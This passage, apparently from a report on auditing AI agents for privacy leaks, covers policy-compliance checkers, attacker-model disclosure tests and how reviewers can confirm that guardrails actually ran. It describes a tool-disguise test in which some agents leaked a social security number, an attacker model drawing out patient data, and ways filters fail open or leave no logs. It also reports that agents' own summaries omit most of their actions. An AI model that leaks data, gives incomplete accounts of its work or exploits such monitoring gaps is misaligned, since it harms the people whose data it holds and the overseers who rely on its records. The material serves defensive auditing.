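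AudAgent first converts a company's privacy policy into a list of entries. Each entry records a type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who else receives it, and how long the company keeps it. For example, OpenAI's policy covers location data such as IP addresses, which the company collects when people use its services. OpenAI uses this data to give more accurate responses, among other purposes, and may share it with hosting providers.

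Four language models extract these entries separately, and AudAgent keeps those that at least three of them found. Zheng and colleagues calculate how much confidence a vote should give. If M models each judge an entry correctly with probability α, their errors are independent, and the entry is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, then after m votes in favour:

P(entry is correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M))

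With α = 0.8, three votes out of four give 1 / (1 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.94. Four votes give more than 0.99, while a two-two split gives 0.5, the same as before the vote. These figures are probably too high, because language models learn from similar text and may misread a clause in the same way. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that treating the votes as independent is an idealisation.

They tried this on the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek, and had a model from each company read them. At least three models agreed on 10 types of data in Anthropic's policy. Claude listed 12, while Gemini listed only 7 and missed device, usage and log information. Voting can also discard a correct answer. Only DeepSeek's model noticed that the retention section of OpenAI's policy mentions temporary chats, so the vote would have dropped that entry.

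As the agent runs, AudAgent uses Presidio to find personal data. AudAgent then labels data from the user "direct" and data from a tool "indirect". If the agent sends the data to a tool, AudAgent records the tool's name as the recipient. It measures retention as the time from an item's first collection to its latest appearance.

AudAgent labels data "relevant" if the data appears again later in the task. This rule can catch an agent that collects data it never uses, but it fails on the clinic's email. The agent put the diagnosis in the email, so AudAgent would label the diagnosis relevant. It would label Reyes's medication, which never left the clinic's systems, irrelevant.

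"Relevant" also has a different meaning on the policy side, where the models apply it to any purpose directly related to improving the service or the user's experience. The purpose check compares the two labels as if they meant the same thing, so passing it is weak evidence that the agent used the data for a proper purpose.

Policies use broad terms such as "contact information", while Presidio reports specific types such as an email address. To check each data flow against the policy, AudAgent matches these terms using a hierarchy of data types, drawn partly from the policy and partly from California's privacy law. It uses a similar hierarchy to sort companies into groups such as advertisers and search providers.

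For each type of data in the policy, AudAgent then builds a small state machine, a program that moves from one stage to the next only when a condition holds. Suppose a policy lets an agent collect email addresses directly from users, use them for the task, share them with Google's office software and keep them for 30 days. When a user types an address, the machine moves to "collected". It moves to "processed" when the agent uses the address, and to "disclosed" if the agent sends it to Google within 30 days. If the agent sends it to a company the policy doesn't cover, the machine has no valid next step and AudAgent reports a violation. It also reports any personal data of a type the policy doesn't mention.

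### What AudAgent found and what it cannot see

In the first experiment, a user gave a Claude-based agent partial information about a friend, Bob, and asked it to search for more and save a fuller contact profile. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data. But the user had added a rule against sending certain personal email addresses to outside tools, and AudAgent flagged the search request that contained Bob's email address. In blocking mode, AudAgent could have stopped the request.

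Without the user's extra rule, AudAgent would not have flagged the disclosure of Bob's email address. Unlike Nissenbaum's five parameters, AudAgent's five fields don't identify the person the data is about. They therefore describe Bob's address and the user's own address the same way, as email addresses the user supplied, even though Bob never agreed to the search.

The second experiment tested whether agents would protect US social security numbers, which none of the four companies' policies explicitly protected. When a user asked the agents to search the web for the user's own number, all four refused. Zheng and colleagues then disguised the search tool as one that saved text to a file. The Claude and Gemini agents used it without warning the user, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the GPT-4o agent refused. These models are now well behind the best ones,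 and the test covered very few requests, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents would make this mistake.

The disguise can also mislead reviewers. In a transcript that contains only the tool's name and arguments, the call would look like an ordinary file save, and the reviewer would need a network record to learn where the number went.

AudAgent can block such cases with a built-in rule that forbids agents from collecting or disclosing any social security number. The rule is easy to apply but ignores context, so it would also stop an agent from saving a user's number to a file on their own computer at their request, even though that would hardly count as a leak.

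Zheng and colleagues also measured how well AudAgent identifies types of personal data. On 100 prompts from one test set, it found 75% of the items, and 86% of its detections were correct. On 100 samples from a harder set, it found 52%, and 64% of its detections were correct. The paper proves that a run which passes the check has complied with the policy, but the proof assumes that AudAgent finds all the sensitive data, so at these rates a pass can't guarantee compliance. AudAgent added only 0.12 to 0.51 seconds for the three agents that could complete the search for Bob, plus a one-time start-up of about 3.7 seconds.

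AudAgent also can't observe what happens to data after it leaves the user's computer. The traffic on the user's machine looks the same whether a search company deletes Bob's address immediately, keeps it for ten years, or sells it to an advertiser. AudAgent's retention figure measures only how long the data keeps reappearing in the agent's own run.

Zheng and colleagues designed AudAgent to work live because a user who reads a log afterwards can't stop a disclosure. An organisation could apply much the same checks to stored transcripts if they include the tool arguments and results. A specific internal rule about outgoing emails would be a more useful standard for these checks than the organisation's public privacy policy, since such policies are often broad enough to permit almost any disclosure to a "service provider".

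### Disclosure by inference

AudAgent checks for personal data that appears in the text, but a recipient can also infer information that the agent never wrote. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested both kinds of leak by having one language model try to extract a secret from another.

The agent under test had a task, such as answering an insurer's questions about a cardiology claim. It also had a profile of the patient, with each item labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose in that setting. For example, the patient's current diagnosis might be labeled appropriate and the family's medical history inappropriate.

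The attacker was a second model that couldn't see the profile. Before each message, it planned its next step and then wrote a polite question that seemed to serve the task. In one conversation, it brought up risk factors and then asked about hereditary markers. The agent revealed that a relative on the patient's mother's side had died of a heart attack.

A third model, the auditor, had access to the secret's true value and checked the conversation after every turn. It reported an explicit leak if the agent's words clearly revealed that value. It reported a leak by inference if the attacker, guessing several times from altered versions of the conversation, gave the same correct answer often enough. Das and colleagues give the example of an agent that mentions repeated psychotherapy sessions and a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant. A reader could infer depression even though the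 agent never uses the word.

The attacker extracted protected information in up to 75% of conversations across the tests. Because this attacker was determined, that figure doesn't estimate how often agents leak data to ordinary customers. The chance of a leak on any one turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges, which suggests that reviewing only the opening messages would miss many of these leaks. An attacker model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was nearly twice as likely to succeed as one with 8 billion.

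Part of the method also works on real logs. A reviewer of the clinic's transcripts already knows the protected facts, because they appear in the database results. The reviewer can give Reyes's diagnosis to a judge model and ask whether the outgoing messages reveal it. This is easier than asking the judge to find every piece of personal data without knowing what to look for.

Whether an inference counts as a leak depends on what the recipient could have guessed anyway. Das and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a sufficiently large rise in its confidence compared with before the conversation. The auditor's rule for detecting inference is looser. It only requires a frequent and correct guess, so a secret that was easy to guess from the start could meet it.

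Suppose a judge model given only Reyes's age and sex predicts epilepsy in 1 of 10 attempts. When it is also given a corrected email that omits the diagnosis but carries the signature of the clinic's epilepsy unit, it predicts epilepsy in 9 of 10. The corrected email therefore reveals almost as much as the original did. Whether this is a leak depends on what the insurer needed. If it needed only the clinic's name, the agent should have left out the unit. If it needed to know which unit would treat the patient, the inference was an unavoidable part of a proper disclosure.

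### Leaks that never reach the final answer

The clinic's agent leaked the diagnosis in a tool call before it told Reyes that the insurer had her confirmation. An auditor who read only the agent's final answers would have passed the run, because that last message contained no leak.

Systems with several agents have more internal channels that can leak data. In the runs *AgentLeak* analysed, the leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 46.7% for memory, both higher than for final outputs. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), the final output passed every privacy check while an internal channel exposed sensitive data.

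The 41.7% is a share of all runs, including any that leaked nothing, although the paper also describes it as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses. The share of leaking runs that such an audit misses is probably higher. If the 68.8% rate covers the same set of runs, at least 68.8% of them leaked somewhere, and the audit would miss between 42% and 61% of the leaking runs. The final output would have leaked in between 27% and 58% of all runs.

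These rates depend on treating a message between two agents as a disclosure. This is reasonable if the second agent belongs to another company, has tools that can send data elsewhere, or writes to a log that more people can read. If both agents run on the same servers under the same access rules, sharing an unnecessary detail may add little risk for the patient. Sending it still breaks a rule that each agent should receive only what it needs, and the second agent could leak it later.

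A reviewer can apply the five parameters to each handover. Suppose the clinic's agent asks a subagent to book an interpreter and passes on the whole patient record. The subagent needs the language, the date and perhaps the patient's name. If an interpreting company runs the subagent, the diagnosis leaves the clinic in that handover, even if the booking it returns is ordinary.

### When people disagree about the norm

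All these methods need someone to decide which data flows are proper, and people don't always agree. Meta found no breach in Robb's case, while Robb objected to what the permission allowed. A more accurate detector or a more complete log wouldn't have brought them closer to agreement.

High scores for judge models can hide this problem. The auditor tested by Das and colleagues had perfect precision and near-perfect recall, but it received the secret's true value, and the researchers had already decided which items were inappropriate to disclose. It therefore only had to recognise a disclosure, which is easier than deciding whether the disclosure was wrong. In AudAgent, four models voted on what a policy contained, so their agreement on an entry doesn't show that the policy is good or fits a particular task.

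The five parameters can help reviewers find out why they disagree. Suppose two reviewers at the clinic judge 50 outgoing emails and disagree about 8. If they fill in the five parameters for each email, they may find that 6 of the disagreements concern the condition of transfer. One reviewer thinks that a patient who writes "tell my insurer about my appointment" has agreed to disclose the reason for it, and the other thinks the patient has agreed to disclose only the date. The clinic can then make one ruling that covers all such requests.

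In an audit, a written policy settles a question like this. Reyes never asked the agent to send her diagnosis, so the email broke the clinic's rule, whatever a reviewer thinks insurers should know. Some policies aren't specific enough to do this. Zheng and colleagues quote a passage in OpenAI's policy that bases retention periods on "a number of factors", including the potential risk, and consider it too vague to turn into a checkable entry.

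Compliance with a policy also doesn't show that the policy is fair to people who never accepted it. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent. The user may have agreed to every permission, but those friends and relatives had no say, even though much of the information is about them. Data protection law may give them rights that the policy leaves out, so a flow can comply with the policy and still be unlawful.

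For each flow, reviewers can record separately whether it broke a written rule and whether the subject would have had good reason to object. The clinic's email broke a rule and gave the subject good reason to object. If Meta's reading of the permission is right, the message with Robb's address broke no rule, but the subject still had good reason to object, which points to a fault in the permission. According to EconoTimes, Robb says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

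## How can a reviewer tell from the records that a guardrail ran?

If the clinic's log records only blocked emails and shows none for March, the output filter may have examined every email and found nothing to stop, or it may have been off all month. Complaints are unlikely to reveal which, because patients and insurers rarely know that a filter exists. Such a gap can therefore last a long time.

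A reviewer therefore needs evidence that a working filter produces even when it has nothing to stop:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict for every request, including passes | The filter examined that request | Whether the verdict was correct |
| The filter's version, threshold and mode at that moment | Which rules applied, and whether the filter could block | Requests that have no verdict |
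| Counts of requests and verdicts, by route | The share of each route that the filter covered | Routes that nobody counts |
| Changes in the usual flag rate | A filter on a busy route has probably stopped or changed | Failures on quiet routes |
| Harmless test inputs | The filter acted on that route at that time | Requests that take a different path |

### Recording passes as well as blocks

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, can label harmless text as well as harmful text. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* gives a sample response in which hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm each have a severity of "safe" and a "filtered" value of false. The prompt and the model's answer have separate labels, so an ordinary question about opening hours would leave evidence that the filter ran on both the question and the answer.

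These labels arrive with the model's response, so the customer's software has to save them. Older versions of the service's interface may not return them. A reviewer should check which version each route uses before treating missing labels as a gap.

Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for running AI models. It can record guardrail checks in CloudTrail, AWS's event log, but customers have to turn on these records and pay extra for them, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. CloudTrail logs ordinary model calls by default, so a company that never changed the settings would have a record of each call but not of the guardrail checks. Logging is also off by default for calls to agents built on Bedrock, so neither those calls nor their guardrail checks would appear.

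Bedrock can also return a trace, a more detailed account of what a guardrail did. AWS's *GuardrailTrace* describes the version for agents, which lists the action as either "INTERVENED" or "NONE", so a guardrail can leave a record even when it doesn't intervene. But a missing trace doesn't prove that there was no guardrail, because the trace can be turned off separately. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists "disabled" as a valid setting for it.

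Software can also send text to a Bedrock guardrail without calling a model. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* explains that, by default, the response includes only what the guardrail detected, so a clean text may produce no findings. A "FULL" setting adds entries for what the guardrail looked for and didn't find, but AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* notes that this setting doesn't cover word filters or regular expressions for sensitive information. If the clinic used a regular expression to catch its patient numbers, text that didn't match would leave no entry for that pattern under either setting.

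UiPath, whose platform runs AI agents alongside other office automation, describes its trace view in *Monitoring guardrails* as a record of triggered guardrails. The view shows the type of detection, its severity, where it occurred and what the platform did. The documentation also says that agent logs capture "all guardrail events", which may or may not include checks that passed. A customer could find out by running one harmless request and checking the logs. OutSystems, which sells a competing platform, says explicitly that its diagnostics show which rules ran and whether each check passed or failed.

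A reviewer can trust a verdict record only as much as the system that wrote it, because someone who controls the log could write verdicts for checks that never took place. Signed evidence from hardware may help with this problem.

### The version, threshold and mode in force

An "allow" verdict means little unless the reviewer knows the filter's settings at the time. UiPath's *Out-of-the-box guardrails* describes a detection threshold between 0 and 1 that users can set for each type of personal data. If a detector gives a home address a score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 would flag it and a threshold of 0.8 would let it through, but both runs would show an active guardrail.

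The filter may also lack the power to block. Bedrock has a "detect mode" for trying out a guardrail, in which it reports what it finds and takes no action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example with these values:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | VIOLENCE | The category that the filter looked for |
| Detected | true | The filter found it |
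| Confidence | LOW | The filter was not very sure |
| Filter strength | HIGH | At this strength, even a low-confidence finding is enough to block |
| Action | NONE | The text went through |

A reviewer can identify the log-only setting only by reading the detection and action fields together. A reviewer who just counted detections would conclude that this guardrail was working well, and one who looked only at the action might think the text was clean.

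UiPath offers a similar "Log" action. Setting its severity level to "Error" only labels the log entry and does not stop the agent. UiPath's *Guardrails* recommends the "Block" action for agents that handle sensitive data in production.

Azure's sample records have no field for the filter's mode, but a reviewer can sometimes infer it from the results. By default, the service blocks text of medium or high severity. A record with "medium" severity and a "filtered" value of false therefore suggests a weaker setting, such as the "Annotate only" mode that Microsoft offers to approved customers. If every record in a month is "safe", the reviewer can't tell from the labels whether the filter would have blocked anything.

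A history of settings changes is useful, but it doesn't replace a record of whether the guardrail ran on each request. UiPath caches its governance policies for five minutes, so a policy that an administrator turns on at 14:00 may not apply to a request at 14:03, even though the settings history would show it as on.

Bedrock's trace can identify the guardrail and its version. The version may be a number or "DRAFT", and a draft is much weaker evidence because people can edit it without changing its name. AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* also describes an origin field that shows whether the calling software requested the guardrail or the account or organisation enforced it. If the software has to request the guardrail each time, a programmer can remove the protection in the next release by deleting a line of code.

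CloudTrail's record is less precise when several guardrails check the same text. Suppose the clinic's privacy guardrail and its parent company's violence guardrail both check an email. The event lists both guardrails and both results but doesn't show which result belongs to which guardrail, and AWS warns against relying on the order. The reviewer would need the trace to find out which guardrail flagged the email.

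### Comparing requests with verdicts

Suppose a company's agents handled 1,000,000 requests in a month and its filter left 997,200 verdicts. That is 99.72% coverage, and the 2,800 missing verdicts could easily pass for occasional timeouts. A count by route shows whether they were:

| Route | Requests | Verdicts if the failures are spread evenly | Verdicts if one route has no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
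| Website chat | 620,000 | 618,264 | 620,000 |
| Mobile app | 310,000 | 309,132 | 310,000 |
| Nightly batch job | 67,200 | 67,012 | 67,200 |
| Contractor's tools | 2,800 | 2,792 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 997,200 | 997,200 |

In the last column, the filter examined nothing that came through the contractor's tools. An alarm that triggers when total coverage drops below 99% would miss this.

The number of verdicts can equal the number of requests even when some requests have no verdict. If the filter retried 2,800 chat requests and logged a second verdict for each, there would be exactly 1,000,000 verdicts, but the contractor's route would still have none. A reviewer can find the missing verdicts by matching each request's ID with its own verdict.

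Reviewers should also count input and output verdicts separately. Kong sells a gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and the models they call. By default, the guardrail policy described in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* checks only inputs, so a company could have a verdict for every request without checking any answers. When a filter checks both, the two counts should differ slightly, because a blocked request usually produces no answer. If the filter blocked 2,000 of the million requests, the reviewer should expect 998,000 output verdicts.

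Some records lack verdicts by design. Azure's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. If the clinic used Whisper on Azure to transcribe phone calls, those transcriptions would have no verdicts, and the clinic would have to decide whether they needed another check.

The request count can also be wrong. When a model streams its answer, CloudTrail logs one event for the call and another with the same name when the answer is complete. A reviewer who counts both events will count each streamed call twice and might conclude that half of those calls had no verdict. AWS advises counting only events of the type "AwsApiCall".

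Totals supplied by vendors can save some of this work. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists counts of guardrail checks, errors and interventions, which customers can split by guardrail version and by input or output. They can't split the counts by route, so a company whose routes all share one guardrail would need its own records for the table above. UiPath's *Governance* describes a function that returns the total number of policy evaluations in a chosen period.

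Another approach is to check each call for a guardrail. Guardrails are optional by default in calls to Bedrock, according to Chakraborty's *Implementing a serverless architecture to detect absence of Guardrails in Amazon Bedrock*. Chakraborty's system reads each new entry in the log of model calls and, if the call succeeded, looks in the output for signs of a guardrail. If it finds none, it adds the call to a table and emails whoever monitors the system.

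The method sends at most one email a day about each user or role, to avoid flooding the inbox. A role that made 10,000 unprotected calls in a day would trigger the same single email as a role that made one, so the reviewer should read the table. The method also requires Bedrock's full record of requests and responses, which gives the organisation another store of personal data to protect. In a company with several AWS accounts, it covers only the accounts that send their logs to it.

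### Changes in the flag rate

The formula for a run of clean transcripts, (1 − p)^n, applies here too, with p as the filter's usual flag rate. If that rate is 0.2% and the requests are independent:

| Requests in a row with no flag | Chance of this if the filter is working |
|---|---|
| 500 | 37% |
| 1,500 | 5% |
| 3,450 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.0045% |

An empty list after 500 requests is therefore unremarkable. After 5,000, the probability is about 0.00005, and the reviewer should look for a fault.

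The probability of a fault also depends on how likely a fault was before the reviewer checked the records. If the reviewer starts with a 1% chance that the filter is off, 500 requests without a flag raise that chance to only about 2.7%. After 5,000, it is about 99.6%, provided that the traffic hasn't changed.

Flags often come in clusters because one user may try the same forbidden request ten times. This makes an absence of flags much weaker evidence that the filter was off. If a filter's flags always came in groups of ten, a rate of 0.2% would mean one group in every 5,000 requests on average. The chance of seeing no flags in 5,000 requests would then be about 37%, the same as for 500 independent requests. A reviewer can largely avoid this problem by counting the users or conversations with at least one flag instead of individual flags.

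Partial failures are harder to detect. If someone switched off the filter on a route with a fifth of the traffic, the overall flag rate might fall from 0.20% to 0.16%. In 5,000 requests, the reviewer would expect 8 flags instead of 10, a difference well within ordinary variation. In a million requests, the expected fall from 2,000 flags to 1,600 would be far too large to be chance, but by then the filter might have been off for weeks.

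The method barely works on low-traffic routes. The clinic's agent sends 2,000 outside emails a quarter, or about 22 a day. At a flag rate of 0.2%, an empty list becomes suspicious only after 1,500 emails, which the agent would take more than two months to send.

A reviewer also can't tell from the flag rate alone why it changed. The rate may fall because a filter broke or because a customer whose traffic was often flagged left, and it may double after the threshold changes. The version and threshold in each verdict record help distinguish these causes.

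### Test inputs that must trigger a verdict

A reviewer who doesn't want to wait for a real violation can send a harmless imitation. The clinic could create a fictional patient, have the agent write an email that contains an invented diagnosis, and address it to a mailbox that the clinic controls. A working output filter should stop it. Checking both the log and the mailbox gives more information than either would alone:

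| Verdict in the log | Did the email arrive? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No | The filter works on this path |
| Detection, but no action | Yes | The filter is in log-only mode |
| Error or timeout | Yes | The filter failed open |
| Allow | Yes | The filter ran but missed the diagnosis |
| None | Yes | The filter didn't run, or it missed the diagnosis and left no record |
| None | No | The filter blocked the email without logging it, or something else stopped the email |

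If the clinic runs this test every hour, it should learn about a complete failure within about an hour. The flag rate on the same route would take more than two months to give even modest evidence of one. The clinic should label its tests and leave them out of the flag rate, since 24 tests a day would outnumber the 22 real emails.

The test has to take the same path as real requests. On Microsoft Q&A, a support forum, a customer reported that a custom content filter on Azure worked in the "Try it out" window but not when an agent called the same model. The reply suggested that the agent's path might not apply the filter as expected. One forum exchange doesn't show how common the fault was, but a test in the "Try it out" window would have given this customer false confidence. UiPath has a separate switch for running a guardrail during evaluations, so a test in an evaluation could fail while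 the guardrail was protecting real users, and a pass there doesn't replace a test in production.

A single test can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. If one of ten servers has lost its filter and each test goes to a random server, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the faulty one. It would take 29 tests to have a 95% chance of reaching it. Sending one test to each server is quicker, where possible.

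### Filters that fail open, and verdicts that come too late

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if Azure's content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response has the HTTP status code 200, which means success, and the only sign of the failure is a message with the code "content_filter_error". When the filter works and blocks a prompt, the status code is 400, which means an error. A dashboard that tracked only status codes would therefore show fewer errors when the filter stopped working.

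Microsoft advises customers to check for the error message, but its documentation is inconsistent about where to look. One page calls the relevant part of the response "content_filter_results" and another calls it "content_filter_result", so a search of old logs should include both names.

Mend, a security software company, avoids this confusion in its guardrail library by marking a check as an error only if the guardrail itself crashed. The library treats a block as a successful check.

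Timeouts are unlikely to be random. A filter probably takes longer on long inputs, so the requests it fails to check may include the ones with the most personal data. If 0.28% of the clinic's checks timed out, most of those runs might be ones where the database returned an unusually long patient record. Reviewers should look at the requests behind the missing verdicts before accepting a small percentage as harmless.

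AWS counts throttled checks (those rejected because of too much traffic) separately from completed checks and errors. A chart of errors would not show them, even if the guardrail rejected thousands of texts. If the clinic's software calls the guardrail directly, the software's code determines whether the email waits or goes out unchecked when a check is throttled.

UiPath's guardrails can also stop running when a customer's entitlement lapses, because they are available only on certain licences. The agents then "simply skip those guardrails" and the runs don't fail. This can happen without any change to the agent's settings, so a licence change is one of the events that should trigger a new test.

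Streaming lets a user read the start of an answer before the model has finished it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, Bedrock holds back each piece of the answer until the guardrail has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends the pieces immediately and scans them in the background. If the guardrail then finds prohibited content, it blocks later pieces, but the user may already have read personal data such as a diagnosis. Azure has a similar mode, in which the filter's signal can lag by up to about 1,000 characters.

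The log of such a run could contain a genuine "block" verdict for text that reached the user. To notice this, a reviewer needs to know when the verdict was made and when each piece of text was sent. For an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the check has to finish before the agent acts.

### What a verdict record needs

A record that settles whether a guardrail covered a particular request needs at least these fields:

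- the ID of the request and the route it took
- what the guardrail examined (input, output or tool call), with a reference to the exact text
- how much of the text it examined
- the guardrail's name and version
- the threshold and the mode, or a policy version from which a reviewer can look them up
- the result, with separate values for pass, detection, error and timeout
- what happened to the request afterwards
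- the time of the verdict and the time of delivery

A guardrail may check only part of a message, so a reviewer needs to know how much text it checked. Bedrock can report this coverage, which AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* expresses in characters of text and numbers of images. If an email has 8,000 characters and the guardrail covered 2,000, an "allow" verdict is based on only a quarter of the email.

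The verdict record can refer to the text by its hash, a short code calculated from the text, instead of storing its own copy of the diagnosis. If the email in the mail server's archive gives the same hash, the guardrail examined that exact email and not an earlier draft.

OpenTelemetry's conventions lack a standard guardrail operation. They may still gain one, since the April 2026 version marked the conventions for model calls as "Development". Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* lists 15 fields for its tracing library, including the guardrail's version, the policy's version and a hash of the input. Only the decision and the type of thing the guardrail examined are required, so a record can be valid without naming the guardrail.

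The main records compare as follows:

| Field | Azure content filtering | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft's OpenTelemetry library | UiPath trace view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Yes, as "safe" | Yes, if the customer turns on the events or the trace | Yes, as an "allow" decision | Only triggered guardrails mentioned |
| What it examined | Prompt or answer | Input or output | Type required, ID optional | Agent, model call or tool |
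| Guardrail version | Not in the sample record | Yes, possibly "DRAFT" | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Threshold | Not in the sample record | Filter strength, in the trace | Through an optional policy version | Not mentioned |
| Log-only mode | Sometimes deducible from the severity | Detection with the action "NONE" | No separate field | Shown by the action taken |
| Failed check | An error message in the response | Separate counts of errors and throttled checks | No separate field | Not mentioned |

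Bedrock's records come closest to covering the list, but a reviewer has to assemble them from several places, and some are off by default. Azure's records show passes and failures most clearly, but the sample doesn't include the filter's configuration, so a customer would need to add it to each saved record.

UiPath also keeps a log for organisation-wide governance policies. UiPath's *GovernancePolicyTrace* describes one row for each policy's verdict, with fields for who or what triggered the evaluation and for the final outcome when several policies applied. This log is closer to a complete record of verdicts than the trace view, but it may not include an individual agent's guardrails.

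### Redaction coverage, and updates that switch off a control

Software that redacts logs needs the same kind of monitoring. For every record it processes, it should log its version and the number of items it replaced, by type, with an explicit zero when it found nothing and a different value when the scan failed. The reviewer can then compare the number of records in the store with the number the software processed.

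A redaction failure is usually quicker to spot than a failure in a filter for rare events, because redaction should happen constantly. Suppose 95% of the clinic's runs contain a patient's name. The chance that three runs in a row have no name to replace is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The clinic's agent runs about 440 times a day, so on a busy morning an alarm for a complete failure could go off within minutes.

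Partial failures can still go unnoticed. Suppose a database update renames the field "date_of_birth" to "dob", and the redaction rule looks only for the old name. The software would keep replacing names, and the total number of replacements might fall by only a few percent. If replacements were counted by type, the count for dates of birth would drop to zero on the day of the update.

These counts show only changes in what the software already recognises. If it has never recognised the clinic's policy numbers, its count for them will stay at zero. Running a different detector on a sample of the redacted logs can find some of what the software missed. The clinic can also plant a canary, such as a unique fake policy number, in a test run and then search every log store for it.

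Updates can switch off a privacy control without anyone intending it. Bedrock's asynchronous mode, for example, doesn't mask sensitive information. A developer who chose it to make a chat window faster could lose the masking.

In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) recommends keeping a record for each privacy test that lists the expected behaviour, the evidence that would count as success, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, and the changes that require someone to run the test again. The clinic's fake-patient email would then go out every hour and after every change to the model, the filter, the database tool or the email tool.

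Kota also warns against accepting a confirmation message as evidence that a setting took effect. An interface could display "saved" while a nightly export kept copying the data. When a customer opts out of having their data used for training, Kota's test creates similar events just before and just after the opt-out, then checks downstream systems to see where each event went. The later events should not appear in any dataset the company could use to train a model.

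Testing before release is not enough. Kota cites VentureBeat surveys in which 42% to 52% of companies that test AI systems before release had shipped one in the past year that passed its tests but later failed in production. Those figures include all kinds of failure, so they don't measure how often privacy controls break.

### Whether the filter worked

A filter can log a verdict on every request and still miss every leak, even if its flag rate is steady. A flag rate of 0.2% could mean that the filter catches every violation, catches half of them, or raises only false alarms.

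Reviewers need examples labelled by people to measure how well a guardrail works. BrowserStack, a software-testing company, offers a tool that runs a guardrail on items that should trigger it and items that should pass, then reports precision and recall. The tool skips any item whose label it doesn't recognise. If a team mistyped half its labels, the score would be based only on the other half, so the team should check how many items the tool used.

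Suppose the clinic tests its filter on 200 emails that disclose something improper and 200 that don't. The filter stops 150 of the improper emails and 6 of the proper ones. Its recall is 75%, and its precision on this set is 150/156, or 96%. As with a judge model, precision would be far lower in real use. If only 2 of the clinic's 2,000 emails in a quarter were improper, the filter would stop one or two of them and about 60 proper ones. Staff who had to release those 60 by hand might raise the threshold or switch the filter to log-only mode.

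For this kind of test, Bedrock's detect mode lets the clinic compare several settings without holding up real emails. Someone then has to turn blocking back on, and the clinic can send the fake-patient email to confirm that it is on. The results apply only to the configuration that the clinic tested. If it measured 75% recall with version 3 of the filter at a threshold of 0.6, and the verdicts for March list version 4 at 0.8, the clinic has no recall measurement for March.

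## What if the log itself is incomplete or has been altered?

An auditor who finds no record of an email can't conclude that the agent never sent it. The log may have failed in one of three ways, and each needs a different check:

| Failure | Example at the clinic | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded the event | The agent's software retries a failed email, and the retry code writes no log entry | The mail server's record, or a test of that path |
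| A record later disappeared or changed | A storage migration loses an hour of entries, or someone deletes "epilepsy follow-up" from one | A gap in the numbering, a backup or a hash chain |
| The record is accurate but lacks a field | The entry has the tool name and the time, but not the recipient | Trying the audit's rules on a test run |

None of these requires dishonesty. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which confusing them would lead to a false accusation. A firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log mentions no approval, and the approval server has lost its log for that hour. The approval may have been in the lost log, so the auditor should record the email as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate fault.

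A missing field usually can't be recovered, and Nian and colleagues point out that recovery is impossible if every entry omitted the field and it left no trace elsewhere. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that logging methods record permissions less consistently than actions. This is a problem for privacy audits because disputes like the one over Matt Robb's address depend on what the user had allowed.

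### Who writes the entry

The agent's own account of its work is the weakest record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned only 9.4% of the session's actions. Because a summary has to leave things out, an auditor can't use one as a list of what happened.

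The application that runs the agent can record much more, because it passes every message between the model and the tools, but its log can still have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the program refused the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete.

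A data service, such as a database or mail server, can record every request that reaches it, whichever program sent it. If a developer gives the clinic's agent a second route to the patient database and forgets to log it, the database's own log should still contain the queries. But that log won't contain the patient's request, so it can't show whether a query was justified. A service's log may not identify the sender either. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. People also use that account, so a person may have sent the fourth. Giving the agent its own account would remove this doubt.

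### Testing coverage: Microsoft Copilot Studio

The simplest way to find events that a system doesn't record is to cause some and look for them. Datadog, a monitoring company, did this with Microsoft Copilot Studio, a service for building agents. As Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, explains, the researchers created a new agent and performed actions that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged. After 30 minutes, the audit log held only two kinds of Copilot Studio event. The researchers waited 24 hours, so that they wouldn't mistake a late entry for a missing one, and then compared the log with the documentation. Four types of event were missing. Their names all begin with "BotUpdateOperation-":

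| Event | What it should record | October 2025 retest | Later retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotAuthUpdate | A change to how users sign in to the agent | Logged | Inconsistent |
| BotAppInsightsUpdate | A change to the agent's App Insights logging, which can include conversations | Logged | Inconsistent |
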